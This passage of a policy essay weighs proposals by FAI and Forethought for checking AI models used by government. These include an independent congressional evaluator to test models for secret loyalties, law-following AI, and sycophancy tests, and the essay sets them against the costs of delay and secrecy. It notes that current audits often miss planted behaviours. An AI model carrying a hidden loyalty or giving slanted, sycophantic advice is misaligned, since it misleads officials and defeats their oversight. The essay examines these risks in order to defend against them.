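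A neutrality rule can therefore introduce a slant of its own. The executive order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, makes clear which kind of bias worried its drafters. A supplier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to find out what officials regard as neutral and train its model to match. This can produce a slant without any official asking for one, even if the supplier believes it is removing bias.

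### An evaluator outside the executive branch

FAI argues for an independent evaluator because the bodies best placed to test models for secret loyalties, such as the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI centre, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less to look for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also controls things AI companies badly want, including government contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions.

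FAI calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets officials check a model also lets them influence it. It proposes that Congress give either the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or a new body the legal power to test both government and commercial models. The results would go to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Another version of the piece, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technology. Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to start testing the commercial models that congressional staff already use.

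An evaluator like this would be most useful against a slant toward the people in power, which the executive's own testers might overlook or be afraid to report. But Congress has factions too, and FAI's argument about access applies to any evaluator. A committee chair could pressure the new evaluator to find bias in models that criticised the chair's party. The evaluator would have less leverage than a president, since it wouldn't control contracts or export licences.

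FAI is also too confident about the technology. It says the technical agenda already exists, but the report it cites, by Banerjee and Aarne, describes all the main methods as significantly underdeveloped. FAI hopes developers will welcome testing because they could then tell officials that nobody can insert a loyalty without detection. Developers couldn't yet truthfully say this, because current audits often miss planted behaviours, and an audit that finds nothing could be falsely reassuring.

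Forethought also proposes strengthening the Government Accountability Office and protecting whistleblowers in national security agencies who talk to Congress. It wants lawmakers to write truthfulness and neutrality requirements into statute, possibly through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which have to pass. It also proposes specifications written for government models, and "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful orders. Such an AI might help to stop a coup, but it could still write the slanted page on General Haas, which breaks no law. Forethought's call for better tests of intellectual honesty and sycophancy addresses slanted advice more directly. It considers the existing tests insufficient.

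### Delay, secrecy and distrust

Spending twenty extra minutes on each of 10,000 briefings a year would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time staff. A government can easily afford that, but a commander with two minutes to approve a strike can't wait for a second briefing. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used a structured debate, but took longer over their plans. It probably makes sense to save the slower checks for appointments, oversight of AI and the use of force, and to test targeting systems before a war instead of during it. Forethought accepts that its rules may slow adoption, which it regards as a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

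Secrecy weakens nearly every safeguard in classified work, where the stakes are highest. Outside researchers can't test a model on a classified network, a second supplier may not have permission to operate there, and legislators often lack access. Inspectors with security clearances could do some of the testing and oversight, but a small group that depends on the agency it inspects for those clearances is less independent than it looks. The agency could help by declassifying the results of tests on invented cases, since these reveal no secrets about real operations.

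Checks can also make officials distrust sound advice, as the warnings about ChatGPT did, and a faction could abuse a complaints procedure to discredit an honest assistant. Reviewers can limit the damage by reporting specific faults. If they report that a page omitted the May inquiry, someone can add it, but if they only warn of possible bias, the minister won't know what to correct.
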